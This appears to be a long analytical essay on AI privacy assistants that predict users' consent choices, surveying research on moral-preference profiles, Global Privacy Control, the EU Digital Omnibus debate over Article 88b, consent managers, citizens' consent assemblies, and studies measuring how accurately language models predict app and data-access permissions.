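Another problem is that the software stores the designer's ratings and uses the user's only for the check. For example, it might store the designer's ratings of 4, 4, 3 and 3 for refusing to share contacts.

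| | Others | Oneself | Social norms | Experience | Similarity to designer's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 11 ÷ 15 = 0.73 |
| Marta | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 11 ÷ 15 = 0.73 |

Jonas and Marta give almost opposite reasons, but both pass the check, and the software then stores the same disposition for both. This last step loses the distinction that justified asking for reasons. The problem would be fairly easy to fix, because the model permits ratings tailored to the individual, but the standard version does not include them.

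Donati and colleagues discuss several ways to handle new situations but don't choose one. The assistant could look for the stored situation that differs from the new one in the fewest features, such as whether the property is private or anyone is watching. If nothing matches exactly, it could instead do nothing or pick an action at random. A random choice would be hard to defend for consent requests, because the assistant might give consent the user would have refused. The 2026 paper contains no new data, so nobody yet knows how well any of these options predicts what users want.

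### A test on privacy decisions

Researchers from the same circle have produced some predictions with a different method. De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, argue that people often cannot state their values and reveal them better when they have to act. They had ten people, aged 21 to 66, play a role-playing game about digital privacy. In groups of five, the players acted as themselves in eight situations from a story about an online scam. They kept diaries of their decisions and later compared the game with their own lives.

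The researchers gave this material to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model released in 2024, and instructed it to analyse the material as an anthropologist would. The model wrote a moral profile of each player in prose. A few days later, the players answered ten new yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code outside a café to get a discount. The model used the profiles to predict their answers and got 81% right. Its accuracy was 68% without the anthropological instructions, and 51%, about chance, without either those instructions or a description of the game.

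This is the most direct evidence that a rich moral profile can help predict privacy decisions, but there is little of it. The 81% comes from only 100 answers by ten people, five of whom had taken part in an earlier role-playing study. De Ninno and colleagues compared the profiles only with other versions of the same model. A simple rule such as "always answer no" might also have done well, because many questions described obvious risks. One player, a former law enforcement officer, came across as an expert in the game but scanned the QR code without checking where it came from. The model predicted only six of this player's ten answers.

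The examples also test caution more than morality. Entering card details on an unfamiliar website is mostly a risk to the user, so correct predictions about it are little evidence that the model captured the user's concern for others. None of the EXOSOUL studies compares a moral profile with a record of past privacy choices on the same requests. Without that comparison, it is hard to know whether the extra questions are worth the user's time. The game alone lasted up to two hours and needed a researcher to run it.

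### Weighing several people's preferences

An assistant can learn from Jonas's profile that he cares about his friends, but not what those friends want. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, argue that software should negotiate between the preferences of everyone it represents or affects. Their example is a drone that monitors the environment. It must always obey aviation rules, but the right balance between good data, undisturbed wildlife and the privacy of people living nearby may vary with the season, the place and local opinion. Designers cannot settle this balance in advance, so Autili and colleagues want designers to specify how the system should collect and update preferences while it runs. Earlier negotiation software mostly bargained over prices, and when it dealt with privacy permissions, it treated personal data as something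 to exchange for money.

*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) presents a small version of an assistant that acts on its users' moral preferences. In its example, a robot in a shopping centre is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks it to take him to the pharmacy. Both have told the robot, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much priority they think different kinds of people deserve.

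| Who should have priority | Alice's rating | Bob's rating |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
| People in a hurry | 3 | 3 |
| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |

The robot evaluates each person's request using the other person's ratings. By Alice's ratings, Bob's age counts for 2 and her own circumstances count for 7 (4 + 3), so she would not give way. By Bob's ratings, his age counts for 4 and Alice's child counts for 5, so he would give way. The robot therefore stays with Alice.

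The robot also tries to protect privacy by introducing personal circumstances one at a time. If it starts with the child, Bob's side accepts at once and Alice's urgency never comes up. If it starts with her urgency, which Bob rates at only 3, it has to introduce the child as well. The order therefore affects how much personal information it uses. In simulations, the robot took at most 1.5 seconds to reach decisions that matched the users' stated preferences. Reichert and colleagues did not test whether real users would consider the decisions fair.

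The same approach could help friends decide whether to post a group photo, but a person's reason for objecting, such as hiding from a former partner, may be more sensitive than the photo itself. Users can withhold this information, but the robot then decides without it, so the most private people risk losing out. The method also relies on users being reasonable. Someone who gave high ratings only to their own circumstances would rarely give way, and the robot would often have to fall back on a rule such as first come, first served. Finally, the robot weighs only registered users' preferences. Most people in Jonas's contact list would have no profile, even though the decision is about their data.

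### Inclinations and moral views

All of this assumes that the profile contains moral preferences. The 2023 questionnaire asks people what they would do ("Do I go in and steal some?"), not whether taking the fruit would be right. By moral preferences, Alfieri and colleagues mean people's "behavioural inclinations" in situations the researchers consider morally significant. They compare this to Alan Turing's approach to intelligence, which looked at how a machine responded instead of defining intelligence. This lets them avoid choosing between moral theories or deciding which answers are correct.

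The disadvantage is that people are often inclined to do things they think are wrong. In the role-playing game, one player gave in to the others and shared an email address, then commented, "I shouldn't have done it". An assistant that followed this player's inclination would share the address, while one that followed their judgement would keep it private. An assistant meant to protect people from choices they make in a hurry or under pressure should follow their judgement.

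The account of preferences as dispositions is a partial answer. Donati and colleagues point out that a kind person may be short with coworkers on a stressful day without ceasing to be kind. The assistant could likewise ignore a lapse and act on the underlying disposition. But it would have to know which choices were lapses. Checking the user's reasons does not reveal this, because a person who takes the fruit, admits they just wanted it and later regrets it has still given a consistent answer.

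There is also a good argument for asking what people would do. Donati and colleagues object that questionnaires about values use terms such as "benevolence", which imply that one answer is better. Asking about actions may reduce the temptation to give flattering answers, though probably not by much. In the 2023 trial, 83 of the 88 participants said they would not raise their own exam grades online, even if they were fairly sure of getting away with it. An assistant could ask users both what they would do and what they think is right, and consult them whenever the answers differed. This would make the questionnaire longer, and moral answers may not be stable in any case, but it would keep the software from treating a user's bad habits as principles.

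### Preferences that are lawful but inconsiderate

A third of the students in the 2022 study had an "opportunist" profile, and as a group they were more likely to use other people's personal information without permission. An assistant that faithfully followed such a user's preferences would share friends' photos and phone numbers whenever the law allowed it. An opportunist's assistant might share a friend's number that Jonas's assistant had refused to share the day before.

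The EXOSOUL researchers accept that their software would serve people with very different values. Alfieri and colleagues write that they do not want to be "moralistic" and that there is no single right way for everyone to behave. Donati and colleagues (2026) compare the software to a free press, which is valuable regardless of what it prints, and call this neutrality "a burden that we have to accept". They add that learning a preference does not mean endorsing it or acting on it, and that built-in legal limits would stop the assistant from breaking the law. They think even dubious preferences are worth recording because they make the profile more realistic.

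These replies deal reasonably well with unlawful preferences, since the assistant will not help a user break the law, even if it knows the user is willing to. The replies are less convincing about lawful preferences that harm others, because the assistant is meant to act on lawful preferences. Donati and colleagues recognise that the outcome depends on the quality of the law, and that stricter laws leave less room for personal preferences. They also acknowledge that empowering users "is not ethically neutral", citing the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that what people want can be biased or harmful.

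The comparison with a free press is only partly apt, because a newspaper mostly spreads opinions, which readers can reject, while an assistant acts. If it uploads someone's phone number, that person cannot undo the upload. Treating all lawful preferences alike is fair between users, but it favours users over the people their choices affect.

A defender could answer that people already share their friends' details by hand, and that an assistant with stricter standards would impose its provider's morality on everyone. This concern is serious, but the assistant could instead decide routine requests itself and return any that involve other people's data to the user, with a note about who is affected. An opportunist could still approve those requests, but would have to do so personally. This would also reassure people who object to deferring to software on moral questions.

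The project has not settled where hard ethics ends. In 2023, Alfieri and colleagues included "commonly understood and received ways of behaviour" in it, as well as the law. The fruit example illustrates the uncertainty. The original question was whether the user would "steal" some, while the 2026 version changes this to "grab one" and notes that many communities accept it. If hard ethics includes shared norms, it may rule out using a friend's photo without asking, whatever the user's profile. The assistant could then make fewer inconsiderate choices, but someone would have to decide which norms count, and users would have less freedom to follow their own.

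## Binding signals, personal terms and collective decisions as alternatives

A privacy assistant has to predict what its user would choose, and some of its predictions will be wrong. Some reformers would rather make prediction unnecessary by having browsers send every website the user's own fixed answer, users offer firms standard terms, or the public decide together what firms may do with data. These schemes would still rely heavily on software, but it would carry out decisions people have already made.

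### A fixed answer that websites must obey

EDRi's *Privacy signals* (2026), a guide from a network of European digital rights groups, calls for an opt-out signal that every website, app and connected device receiving it must respect. The best-known signal is Global Privacy Control (GPC), published as a draft web standard in W3C's *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025). Its editors include a computer scientist, a browser maker and a consumer advocate.

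GPC works by adding one line, "Sec-GPC: 1", to each request the browser sends to a site. According to MDN's developer reference page *Sec-GPC*, the 1 means that the user does not want their information sold to or shared with third parties. 1 is the only value the signal can have. If the user has not switched GPC on, the browser leaves the line out, which could mean that the user is happy to share or has never thought about it.

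The signal is simple enough to work without a profile, so nobody has to collect information about users' views to protect their privacy. Users also know in advance which signal their browser will send each site, and a misleading banner cannot change it.

However, a signal is only useful if sites respond to it. Users could send an earlier signal, Do Not Track, to ask sites not to track them. It failed because browsers were slow to adopt it and nothing forced sites to comply, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026). GPC has legal force in several US states. In California, firms may generally sell an adult's personal data until that person opts out, and businesses covered by the state's rules must treat GPC as a valid opt-out. http.dev's technical reference *Sec-GPC* traces the signal's legal force to 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million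 to settle a case about ignoring such opt-outs.

Most people still do not send the signal. Chrome and Safari do not offer it, and Firefox sends it by default only in private browsing, but Brave and DuckDuckGo switch it on for everyone. In January 2026, Czarnecki's *Intent to Prototype* (2026) proposed building a trial version for Chromium, the open-source software underlying Chrome. A California law signed in October 2025 requires browser makers to include an opt-out setting from January 2027.

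Some tracking continues even when a browser sends the signal. W3C's *WG New Spec*, a request for technical review of GPC, cites research on cookies that are set on a site where the user accepted tracking and then send data from other sites before the user has consented there. Switching on GPC reduced the number of these cookies by 30% on average. Rejecting banners on later visits could reduce it by a further 32%.

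### Article 88b and the European cookie banner

European law starts from the opposite default. *Open Letter* (2026), by the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb, points out that the EU prohibits online tracking unless the user agrees to it. A signal that only refuses would therefore give Europeans little new legal protection, and its main benefit would be to spare them consent banners. But a study reported in Rijo's *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (2026) found that GPC could reduce the number of European banners but not eliminate them under present law. The consent rule covers storing or reading information on a device, whether or not anyone later sells it.

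In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to give signals legal force through a new Article 88b of the GDPR, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The article would have obliged websites to accept and respect choices that users made through software. PPC Land (2026), a news site about online advertising, reports that the draft would have given websites 24 months to comply and all but the smaller browser makers 48 months to build in the signal. Users could still have made different choices for different sites and purposes. Media companies would have been exempt, so news sites might have kept the banner.

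The Commission's proposal contains a parallel clause for the EU's own institutions that lets software decline any request but give consent only if the usual legal conditions are met.

Advertisers objected to the likely cost. A study by Implement Consulting Group, produced for Google, estimated that consent rates would fall by at least 60 to 65% and that European businesses would lose €40–50 billion a year in revenue from advertising. The estimate relies on data from seven EU markets, where the share of traffic that advertisers could track fell by about 45 percentage points after Apple made iPhone apps ask permission to track users. noyb called the figures "completely far-fetched" because they assumed a central switch that would turn off all advertising, whereas the Commission's draft allowed exceptions for individual sites.

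Both sides expect many people to refuse once refusing is easy. noyb cites research that only 3 to 10% of users want to be tracked, although up to 90% consent when shown manipulative banners. The true figure is uncertain, since users in Farronato and colleagues' experiment often accepted all cookies even without manipulation. But if noyb is roughly right, much of the revenue at stake depends on consent that people did not mean to give. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) similarly argued in *Consumer concerns on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that rejecting signals because people would probably use them to refuse tracking would contradict the GDPR's aim of putting people in control.

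The member states' governments sided with the advertisers. On 18 June 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents them, published a negotiating text without Article 88b. Germany, France and Poland had pushed for the deletion, according to noyb. On 10 September, 19 consumer groups, digital rights organisations, businesses and research centres asked the Council's Irish presidency to restore the article. They also asked members of the European Parliament to broker a compromise, and the Commission to defend its own proposal. The groups opposed most of the Digital Omnibus, but considered Article 88b its only simplification that would benefit ordinary people.

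The appeal did not persuade the Council. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the position the member states agreed on 21 October leaves out Article 88b and also Article 88a, which would have moved the cookie rules into the GDPR.

| | Commission draft, November 2025 | Council text, June 2026 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
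| Duty to obey automatic signals | yes | no | no |
| Refusal with one click | yes | yes | yes |
| Wait before asking again after a refusal | 6 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Law that contains the cookie rule | GDPR | GDPR | ePrivacy Directive |

The Council would reduce the number of banners differently, by no longer requiring consent for certain purposes, such as counting a site's own visitors anonymously or measuring advertisements chosen only to match the page. Tracking people across websites would still require consent. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German analysis, concludes that the banner would remain but appear less often. Member states would have 24 months to apply the changes, because the rule would stay in a directive, which they have to write into national law.

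Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but not to save the signal. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany thought even four months was too long to wait before asking again and wanted three.

None of this is law yet. The Parliament still has to adopt its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the institutions cannot begin until it does. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's camps were still far apart in early October. The Parliament could restore Article 88b, but it would then have to persuade the governments that removed it.

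### What a signal leaves out

The main objection to signals is that they are coarse. An IETF draft for a more detailed cookie signal notes that GPC covers only the selling and sharing of data. Kyi and colleagues point out that users often want to give a site the data it needs for a particular task and refuse the rest. A single value cannot express that. GPC would partly address Marta's worry about promotional messages, because it is an instruction to firms not to sell her details. It cannot express Jonas's concern, which is about his friends' phone numbers, not his own data.

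Polish business chambers raised a legal version of this objection in a joint statement published by Lewiatan (2026), an employers' confederation. They accepted that a signal can communicate a refusal to many sites, but doubted that a general setting can give valid consent, because the GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed. They therefore wanted Article 88b deleted. The objection doesn't justify deleting it, since a signal that could only refuse would still save people a lot of clicking. BEUC instead asked for signals that let users make specific choices.

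The Vienna University of Economics worked with noyb and other groups to develop Advanced Data Protection Control, a signal that lets users agree to particular purposes and firms. Someone could, for example, allow a local newspaper to measure its audience while refusing everyone else. But detailed signals bring back the burden that signals were supposed to remove. Ten purposes at each of a hundred sites would make a thousand settings, and few people would fill them in.

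The browser would refuse by default, and an assistant could suggest exceptions based on the user's preferences, such as letting a bookshop remember past purchases. If it made no suggestion, the refusal would stand, so a gap in its knowledge would reduce the user's convenience but not their privacy. The assistant could also check whether sites comply with GPC. A site can publish a small file declaring whether it intends to honour the signal, and the assistant could compare that declaration with what the site does after receiving the signal.

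### Consent services in Germany and India

Germany and India have created a legal role for intermediaries that manage consent. These intermediaries do less than a privacy assistant, because they mainly store and pass on the user's decisions.

Germany's regulation on consent management services took effect in April 2025. A recognised service records a user's choices about cookies and passes them to participating websites, so those sites do not have to keep asking. The federal data protection commissioner checks that a service is independent and secure before recognising it, and recognised the first, Consenter, in October 2025. But websites are free to ignore these services, and a site that obtains more consent from its own banner has little reason to take part. Article 88b would have solved this problem.

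India's scheme has a wider scope. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets people give, review and withdraw consent through a "consent manager", a company registered with the national Data Protection Board. The rules published in November 2025 require a consent manager to be an Indian company worth at least 20 million rupees, to avoid conflicts of interest with the firms that request data, and to pass data along in a form it cannot read. The rules scheduled registration to open in November 2026 and most duties on firms that handle data to follow in May 2027, so there is hardly any experience to judge the scheme by.

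A consent manager gives users one place to see and withdraw permissions they have forgotten. It does not reduce the number of decisions much, because someone still has to choose what to allow. An assistant could recommend those choices and use the consent manager's records to find old permissions that no longer match the user's preferences. The ban on consent managers reading the data would also be a good model for assistants, although an assistant that judged the contents of a photo or message could not comply with it.

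### Terms that the user offers

The American writer Doc Searls thinks that repairing consent is a mistake. In *Hey Europe* (Searls, 2026), he argues that consent is meaningless as long as websites set all the rules, provide all the mechanisms and keep all the records. Users can do only what the site's buttons allow. He expects the advertising industry to obey the letter of any consent rule while defeating its purpose, because it earns its money from surveillance. On this view, making the banner clearer or having an assistant click it still limits the user to the options the site offers.

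Searls proposes a contract in which the user makes the offer, reversing the usual order in which the website presents its terms and the visitor accepts them. The technical standard for it, IEEE 7012, is called MyTerms and is about a year old.

Suppose Marta visits an online shop. She has already picked an agreement from a short public list kept by a non-profit, perhaps one that lets a firm use her data only to provide the service she asked for. Her browser offers this agreement to the shop's software, which accepts or declines it. If the shop accepts, both sides keep an identical record. If the shop later sells her address, she can point to the promise it made to her instead of arguing about what a vague privacy policy meant.

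The list is modelled on Creative Commons, a set of standard licences that let authors tell others how they may use their work. Marta would have to read and understand a handful of agreements once, instead of a separate privacy policy for every site. She would also keep her own record of what each firm agreed to, which almost nobody has today.

The proposal depends on firms accepting the terms, and the standard does not oblige them to. Creative Commons licences work partly because copyright already prevents others from using a photograph without permission, so anyone who wants to use it has a reason to accept the licence. A website that Marta wants to visit has less reason to accept her terms. It can decline them and show its usual banner, and losing one visitor will hardly affect it.

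Searls replies that there are many such visitors. He cites an estimate that 1.77 billion people block advertisements and calls this the biggest boycott in history. The figure suggests widespread dislike of online advertising. But an ad blocker works without the website's agreement, and many users may only want faster pages or fewer interruptions. They might not leave a site that declined their terms.

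Some firms could still have good reasons to accept. A shop that earns nothing from tracking could drop its banner and advertise that it respects customers' terms. Firms that depend on targeted advertising have the least reason to accept, and their practices are the ones people most want to limit. The law could change this by requiring sites to respond to terms that a browser offers. That may be why Customer Commons, a non-profit that Searls co-founded, argued for keeping Article 88b, even though Searls wants Europe to stop trying to fix consent. The article would have let people express their choices through their own software.

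Enforcement is another weakness. A broken promise about an email address may cause a loss too small to justify a lawsuit, and Marta may never find out. A regulator or consumer group could act for many users at once, and identical contracts would make their claims easier to combine.

An assistant could choose which agreement to offer each kind of firm, explain what the user would lose if a firm declined, and look for signs of a breach, such as promotional messages to an address that Marta gave only to the shop. If firms began to make counter-offers, the assistant could assess them too, but it would then have to guess what its user would accept, which would bring back the uncertainty that contracts were meant to avoid.

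### Data that reveals other people

People often can't protect themselves just by making choices about their own data, as signals and contracts require, because much personal data is about several people. Contact lists and group photos are examples, and so are DNA tests, because one sibling's result reveals a good deal about the other.

Suppose that Nadia, a friend of Jonas, does not want a messaging company to have her phone number. Several people have the number in their phones, and each has a 90% chance of refusing to share their contacts with the company. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them shares Nadia's number is

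1 − 0.9ⁿ

where n is the number of people who have it.

| People who have Nadia's number | Chance that at least one shares it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

The 90% figure is invented and generous. Even so, with 20 contacts, Nadia will probably fail to keep her number from the company, although nearly everyone she knows refuses to share it and she has never agreed to anything. Jonas's refusal is considerate but hardly changes the result. Perfectly accurate assistants for all her contacts would not protect her either, because the few who really wanted to share her number would still do so.

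Firms can also learn about a person from other people's data. If a company finds, among users who consented, that a certain pattern of purchases usually means a pregnancy, it can infer that a customer with the same pattern is probably pregnant, even if she told it nothing about her health. Refusing consent doesn't prevent this, because the company can still find the pattern in other users' data.

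The harm may also be shared. Kyi and colleagues note that a single instance of data collection often seems trivial, and that the effects become clear only when many instances are combined. A person deciding about one request cannot weigh these effects. In other cases nobody can ask everyone affected, as with cameras in public places, smart speakers that record visitors, or old posts that a firm wants to reuse to train an AI model.

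### Consent assemblies

Kyi and colleagues propose that representative groups of citizens make some of these decisions for everyone. Their "consent assemblies" draw on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public study a question and recommend an answer. Ireland has used citizens' assemblies to discuss abortion and same-sex marriage.

A regulator or company would first submit a written request describing the planned use of data, the reasons for it and its likely effects. In existing assemblies, organisers typically invite 10,000 to 30,000 people at random. They then choose 30 to 200 members by lottery from those who volunteer, balancing the selection so that members resemble the population in traits such as age, sex and income. A consent assembly might also balance its members by how much they care about privacy. Members would hear from the company, regulators, lawyers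 and campaigners, discuss the request in small groups with a neutral facilitator, and then approve it, refuse it or set conditions.

Holding an assembly for every company would be impractical, so members would decide on each purpose for using data, such as measuring the success of advertisements. They could set different conditions for different kinds of organisation and data. For example, they might let hospitals reuse patients' records to improve care but forbid social networks from using any health data.

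The best argument for collective decisions is that they give the work of understanding a request to people who have time for it. A large citizens' assembly has about 100 members and meets for around 20 days, which at eight hours a day makes 16,000 hours of careful attention. A hundred such assemblies would take 1.6 million hours, less than half a percent of the time the European Commission estimates EU residents spend on cookie banners each year. That total excludes the time of staff and experts, and the banners would disappear only if the assemblies' decisions replaced them. But the members would understand what they were agreeing to, which hardly any individual user does.

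Kyi and colleagues regard AI assistants as a poor substitute. Predicting what a user would agree to takes a lot of data about that user, who may not know what the predictions reveal. An inaccurate or malicious agent could leave people with less control than before. An assistant that keeps its profile on the user's own device would reduce the first problem, but it would still make choices on one user's behalf that affect many other people.

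Some evidence from other settings suggests that assemblies could reach agreement. A study of existing assemblies found that 75% of their proposed policies had the support of more than 90% of members. In a separate study, participants who had to make shared privacy choices for connected devices agreed in 97.5% of scenarios, after just over three minutes on average. Neither result shows how a whole country would react to an assembly's decision about its data, and some people in the device study may have given way to avoid an argument. Kyi and colleagues have not yet held a consent assembly. They developed the idea through two imagined scenarios, which an outside expert on citizens' assemblies reviewed.

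The main objection is that collective decisions can override people with unusual needs. Someone hiding from a violent former partner may have much more to lose from location tracking than most people. A representative assembly of 100 might include one or two members in this position, but the others could outvote them even if a decision required 75% support. Kyi and colleagues acknowledge that people who value privacy highly may be dissatisfied with the result, and suggest that vulnerable groups could hold their own assemblies.

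Alternatively, the assembly could set a limit and leave individuals free to refuse more. If it allowed shops to analyse purchases, someone who objected could still opt out, and an assistant could find the uses that this person would probably want to refuse. This would work well for direct uses of a person's own data, but it would do little about inferences drawn from other people's data, because those depend on what the majority allows. People who wanted to share more than the assembly permitted could not do so, although they could ask a later assembly to reconsider.

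### Legal limits instead of consent

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the American legal scholar Daniel Solove argued against relying on individual consent. He wrote that people do not read privacy notices, and misjudge the risks when they do. He argued that even a perfectly informed and rational person would have difficulty, because there are too many organisations to deal with and harm often results from combining pieces of data that seemed harmless when the person gave them away.

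An assistant can read every notice and deal with thousands of organisations, but it cannot know what a firm will be able to infer in ten years by combining today's running route with data that does not exist yet. The user does not know either, so the assistant has no well-informed preference to predict.

Solove called the problem a dilemma because banning uses of data that some people would freely accept also takes away their control. In *Murky Consent* (2024), he proposed instead that the law should treat most privacy consent as doubtful, somewhere between real agreement and none. Clicking "accept" would give a firm only weak and limited permission. The firm would still have duties that the user could not waive, such as being loyal to the people whose data it held, respecting their reasonable expectations and not exposing them to unreasonable risks.

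For example, a running app whose users had agreed to location tracking could show them their routes, but it could not sell those routes to someone who wanted to know when their houses were empty, even if its policy mentioned "sharing with partners". The limit would protect people who had not read the policy. If it covered data about other people, it would also protect Nadia, who never saw the policy.

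Like assemblies, legal duties can override the preferences of minorities, because someone has to decide which expectations are reasonable and which risks are not. A few users might happily sell their running routes for a free subscription. Preventing such sales hurts these users, but usually less than the sales would hurt the people harmed by them. The argument for prevention is weaker when a use carries little risk or benefits many people, as with medical research, because a strict rule could block something most of the people affected would support.

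Broad duties also leave many ordinary choices open, such as whether to share a route with friends, join a research project or let a shop remember a clothing size. Users differ on these choices, and an assistant could help with them. If the law had already ruled out the most harmful uses, less damage would result when the assistant mistakenly gave permission, and users could reasonably let it decide more without asking them.

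## Whether an assistant can know what the user would choose

An assistant can predict its user's choices only if the user's preferences are fairly settled, and people are less consistent than a stored profile implies.

### Whether users have settled preferences

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested how often people give the same answer to the same moral question. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, based on details such as how long each had waited and how many years of life each would gain. They answered 60 of these questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and details reordered to make them harder to recognise.

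The larger of the two experiments had 52 participants who answered at least half of the questions. Participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three questions where almost everyone agreed, but only 86 to 88% of the time on three that divided them. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to any of these six questions. Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes, because participants spent longer on the answers that went against their usual choice. Participants also switched more often when their own priorities favored the two patients almost equally.

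This limits how accurate any assistant can be. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a difficult question 86% of the time. An assistant that knew the usual answer would still be wrong 14% of the time. One that had heard only a single earlier answer, and repeated it, would do worse, because that answer might have been an unusual one. If the answers are independent, the chance that two of them match is

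0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, not much more than the 73% for models of different people. Part of the disagreement arises because each model had only 60 answers to learn from. Even models of an imaginary, perfectly consistent person agreed on just 89% of pairs. Even so, a single questionnaire may capture views someone holds only that day along with their lasting ones.

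Allocating kidneys is a more serious choice than accepting cookies, so these percentages may not apply to privacy. The pattern still raises doubts about personal profiles. An assistant needs a profile only for requests that people would answer differently, and individuals in this experiment were least consistent on the questions that divided the group.

### Why past clicks and stated wishes can both mislead

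People who say they worry about their data often share it anyway, a conflict that researchers call the privacy paradox.

Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, found a moderate gap between the permissions people say they would grant and those they have granted. They asked smartphone users which permissions they would give to various apps, and 184 of the participants also reported the settings on their own phones. Participants said they would allow 77% of the 472 permissions they had already granted, but only 64% of those for the camera. Some of the mismatches may be old settings that users had not reconsidered.

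Past clicks can mislead an assistant because they record what people did to get past a request. *Dark Patterns in the Interaction with Cookie Banners* (2021) cites research suggesting that most visitors agree to cookies only as a "necessary evil" to reach a page. The design of the request also affects the answer. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites an analysis of the top 500 German websites, which found that 86% of those with a "reject" option used visual cues to steer people towards accepting. In *SusBench* (2025), researchers added manipulative designs to real consumer websites. Their 29 participants were especially likely to fall for preselected options, misleading wording and hidden information.

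Stated wishes avoid this manipulation, but people usually express them without a particular request in mind. Marta might say that she never shares her location, and then want a taxi to find her. An assistant that took her literally would wrongly refuse to share it with the taxi app, while one that looked only at her clicks on cookie banners would conclude that she does not mind advertisers tracking her.

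### Predictions from a written privacy statement

Groschupp and colleagues tested whether a language model could decide app permissions from a short description of the user's wishes. Their 307 participants lived in the United States and the United Kingdom and had a median age of 42. They typically spent about eight minutes answering four questions, such as how they weigh privacy against convenience and which information they consider sensitive. The researchers gave these answers to the model as a "privacy statement".

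The participants then decided whether 14 popular apps could use data and functions such as their contacts, location and camera. Some requests named only the app and the permission, while others came with screenshots and a scenario, such as pressing a button to phone a driver. This produced 14,682 decisions to compare with the model's.

Six language models given no privacy statement matched the majority's answer on 75 to 86% of the requests. Matching individuals was harder. GPT-4o agreed with 66.5% of individual decisions without the statements and 70.4% with them, while a Mistral model improved from 67.4% to 69.9%. Refusing every request would have matched about 56%.

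The statements changed the type of error more than the number of errors. GPT-4o's wrong grants fell from 16.4% of all decisions to 10.4%, while its wrong refusals rose from 17.2% to 19.2%. Participants allowed only about 44% of the requests, so the personalised model refused more than two-fifths of the requests they had allowed, which many users would find tiresome.

The averages also hide large differences between people. The personalised GPT-4o agreed with some participants on every decision and with one on only 22% of them. At the extremes, adding a statement raised agreement by 55 percentage points for one person and lowered it by 33 for another. It seemed to help most when people had firm views and acted on them, like the participant who wrote, "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs". It lowered agreement when people's statements contradicted their choices. These explanations are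 tentative because they come from an informal look at 20 participants.

Sometimes a user's preference conflicts with good security practice. The researchers included six requests that they thought users should refuse, because the access had no apparent benefit or was unrelated to the app's purpose or current activity. Participants allowed these 45% of the time. The personalised GPT-4o refused them 87% of the time, which was usually the safer choice but often counted as an error because the participant had allowed the request. Personalising the Mistral model with users' statements doubled its wrong grants on these six requests, from 4.4% to 8.8% of decisions.

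If a user writes that apps may have whatever they request, an assistant that predicts the user's choices should grant even a pointless request. Refusing might be sensible, but the assistant would then be judging what is good for the user rather than predicting what they would choose.

Participants also reviewed some of the model's decisions and its reasons for them. In 611 cases, the model and the participant had disagreed about whether to allow access, and participants changed their minds to agree with the model in 49% of these. They accepted its decision about 60% of the time when it had refused a request they had allowed, but only 27% of the time when it had allowed a request they had refused.

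Groschupp and colleagues estimate that the model made the right choice 79 to 99% of the time, depending on the type of request. They count a disagreement as a success for the model if the participant was persuaded to agree with it or if it gave the answer the researchers considered correct. This method favors the model, because participants read its arguments but none for their original choice. The researchers acknowledge that an explanation can be persuasive without being right.

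They also tried letting the model act only when it was confident. With the strictest threshold for granting and a loose one for refusing, it decided 64% of the requests and made no wrong grants. However, the other published figures imply that it avoided wrong grants by granting almost nothing. Without thresholds, the personalised model had refused about 64% of all requests, so with them it seems to have kept its refusals and passed nearly everything else to the user. About 30% of its decisions were wrong refusals.

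### Predictions from past permissions

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, used people's earlier decisions instead of a statement. They studied AI agents, which need personal data to carry out tasks such as booking a flight. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data, participants could choose to always share it, share it but be asked next time, withhold it but be asked next time, or never share it.

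The prediction software combined each user's history with collaborative filtering, which predicts a choice from those of similar users. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, received the user's earlier decisions, some background such as their age and attitude to privacy, and the filtering system's most confident predictions. It then predicted decisions that the researchers had withheld from it.

The combined software was right 85.1% of the time. The language model achieved 84.4% without collaborative filtering, and collaborative filtering achieved 83.3% by itself, so combining them added little. The user's history was much more important. Accuracy was only 66.9% with no past decisions from the user, and rose to 77.7% with decisions from one to four tasks.

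These figures are less impressive than they look, because most of the correct answers were the same. Of the 7,563 decisions in the test, 5,244 were to share the data, so accepting every request would have been right 69.3% of the time. The software did worse than that until it had seen some of the user's choices. The 85% result is also not clearly better than the 70% in Groschupp and colleagues' study, where always refusing would have been right 56% of the time. In both studies, the software beat the best fixed answer by about 15 percentage points.

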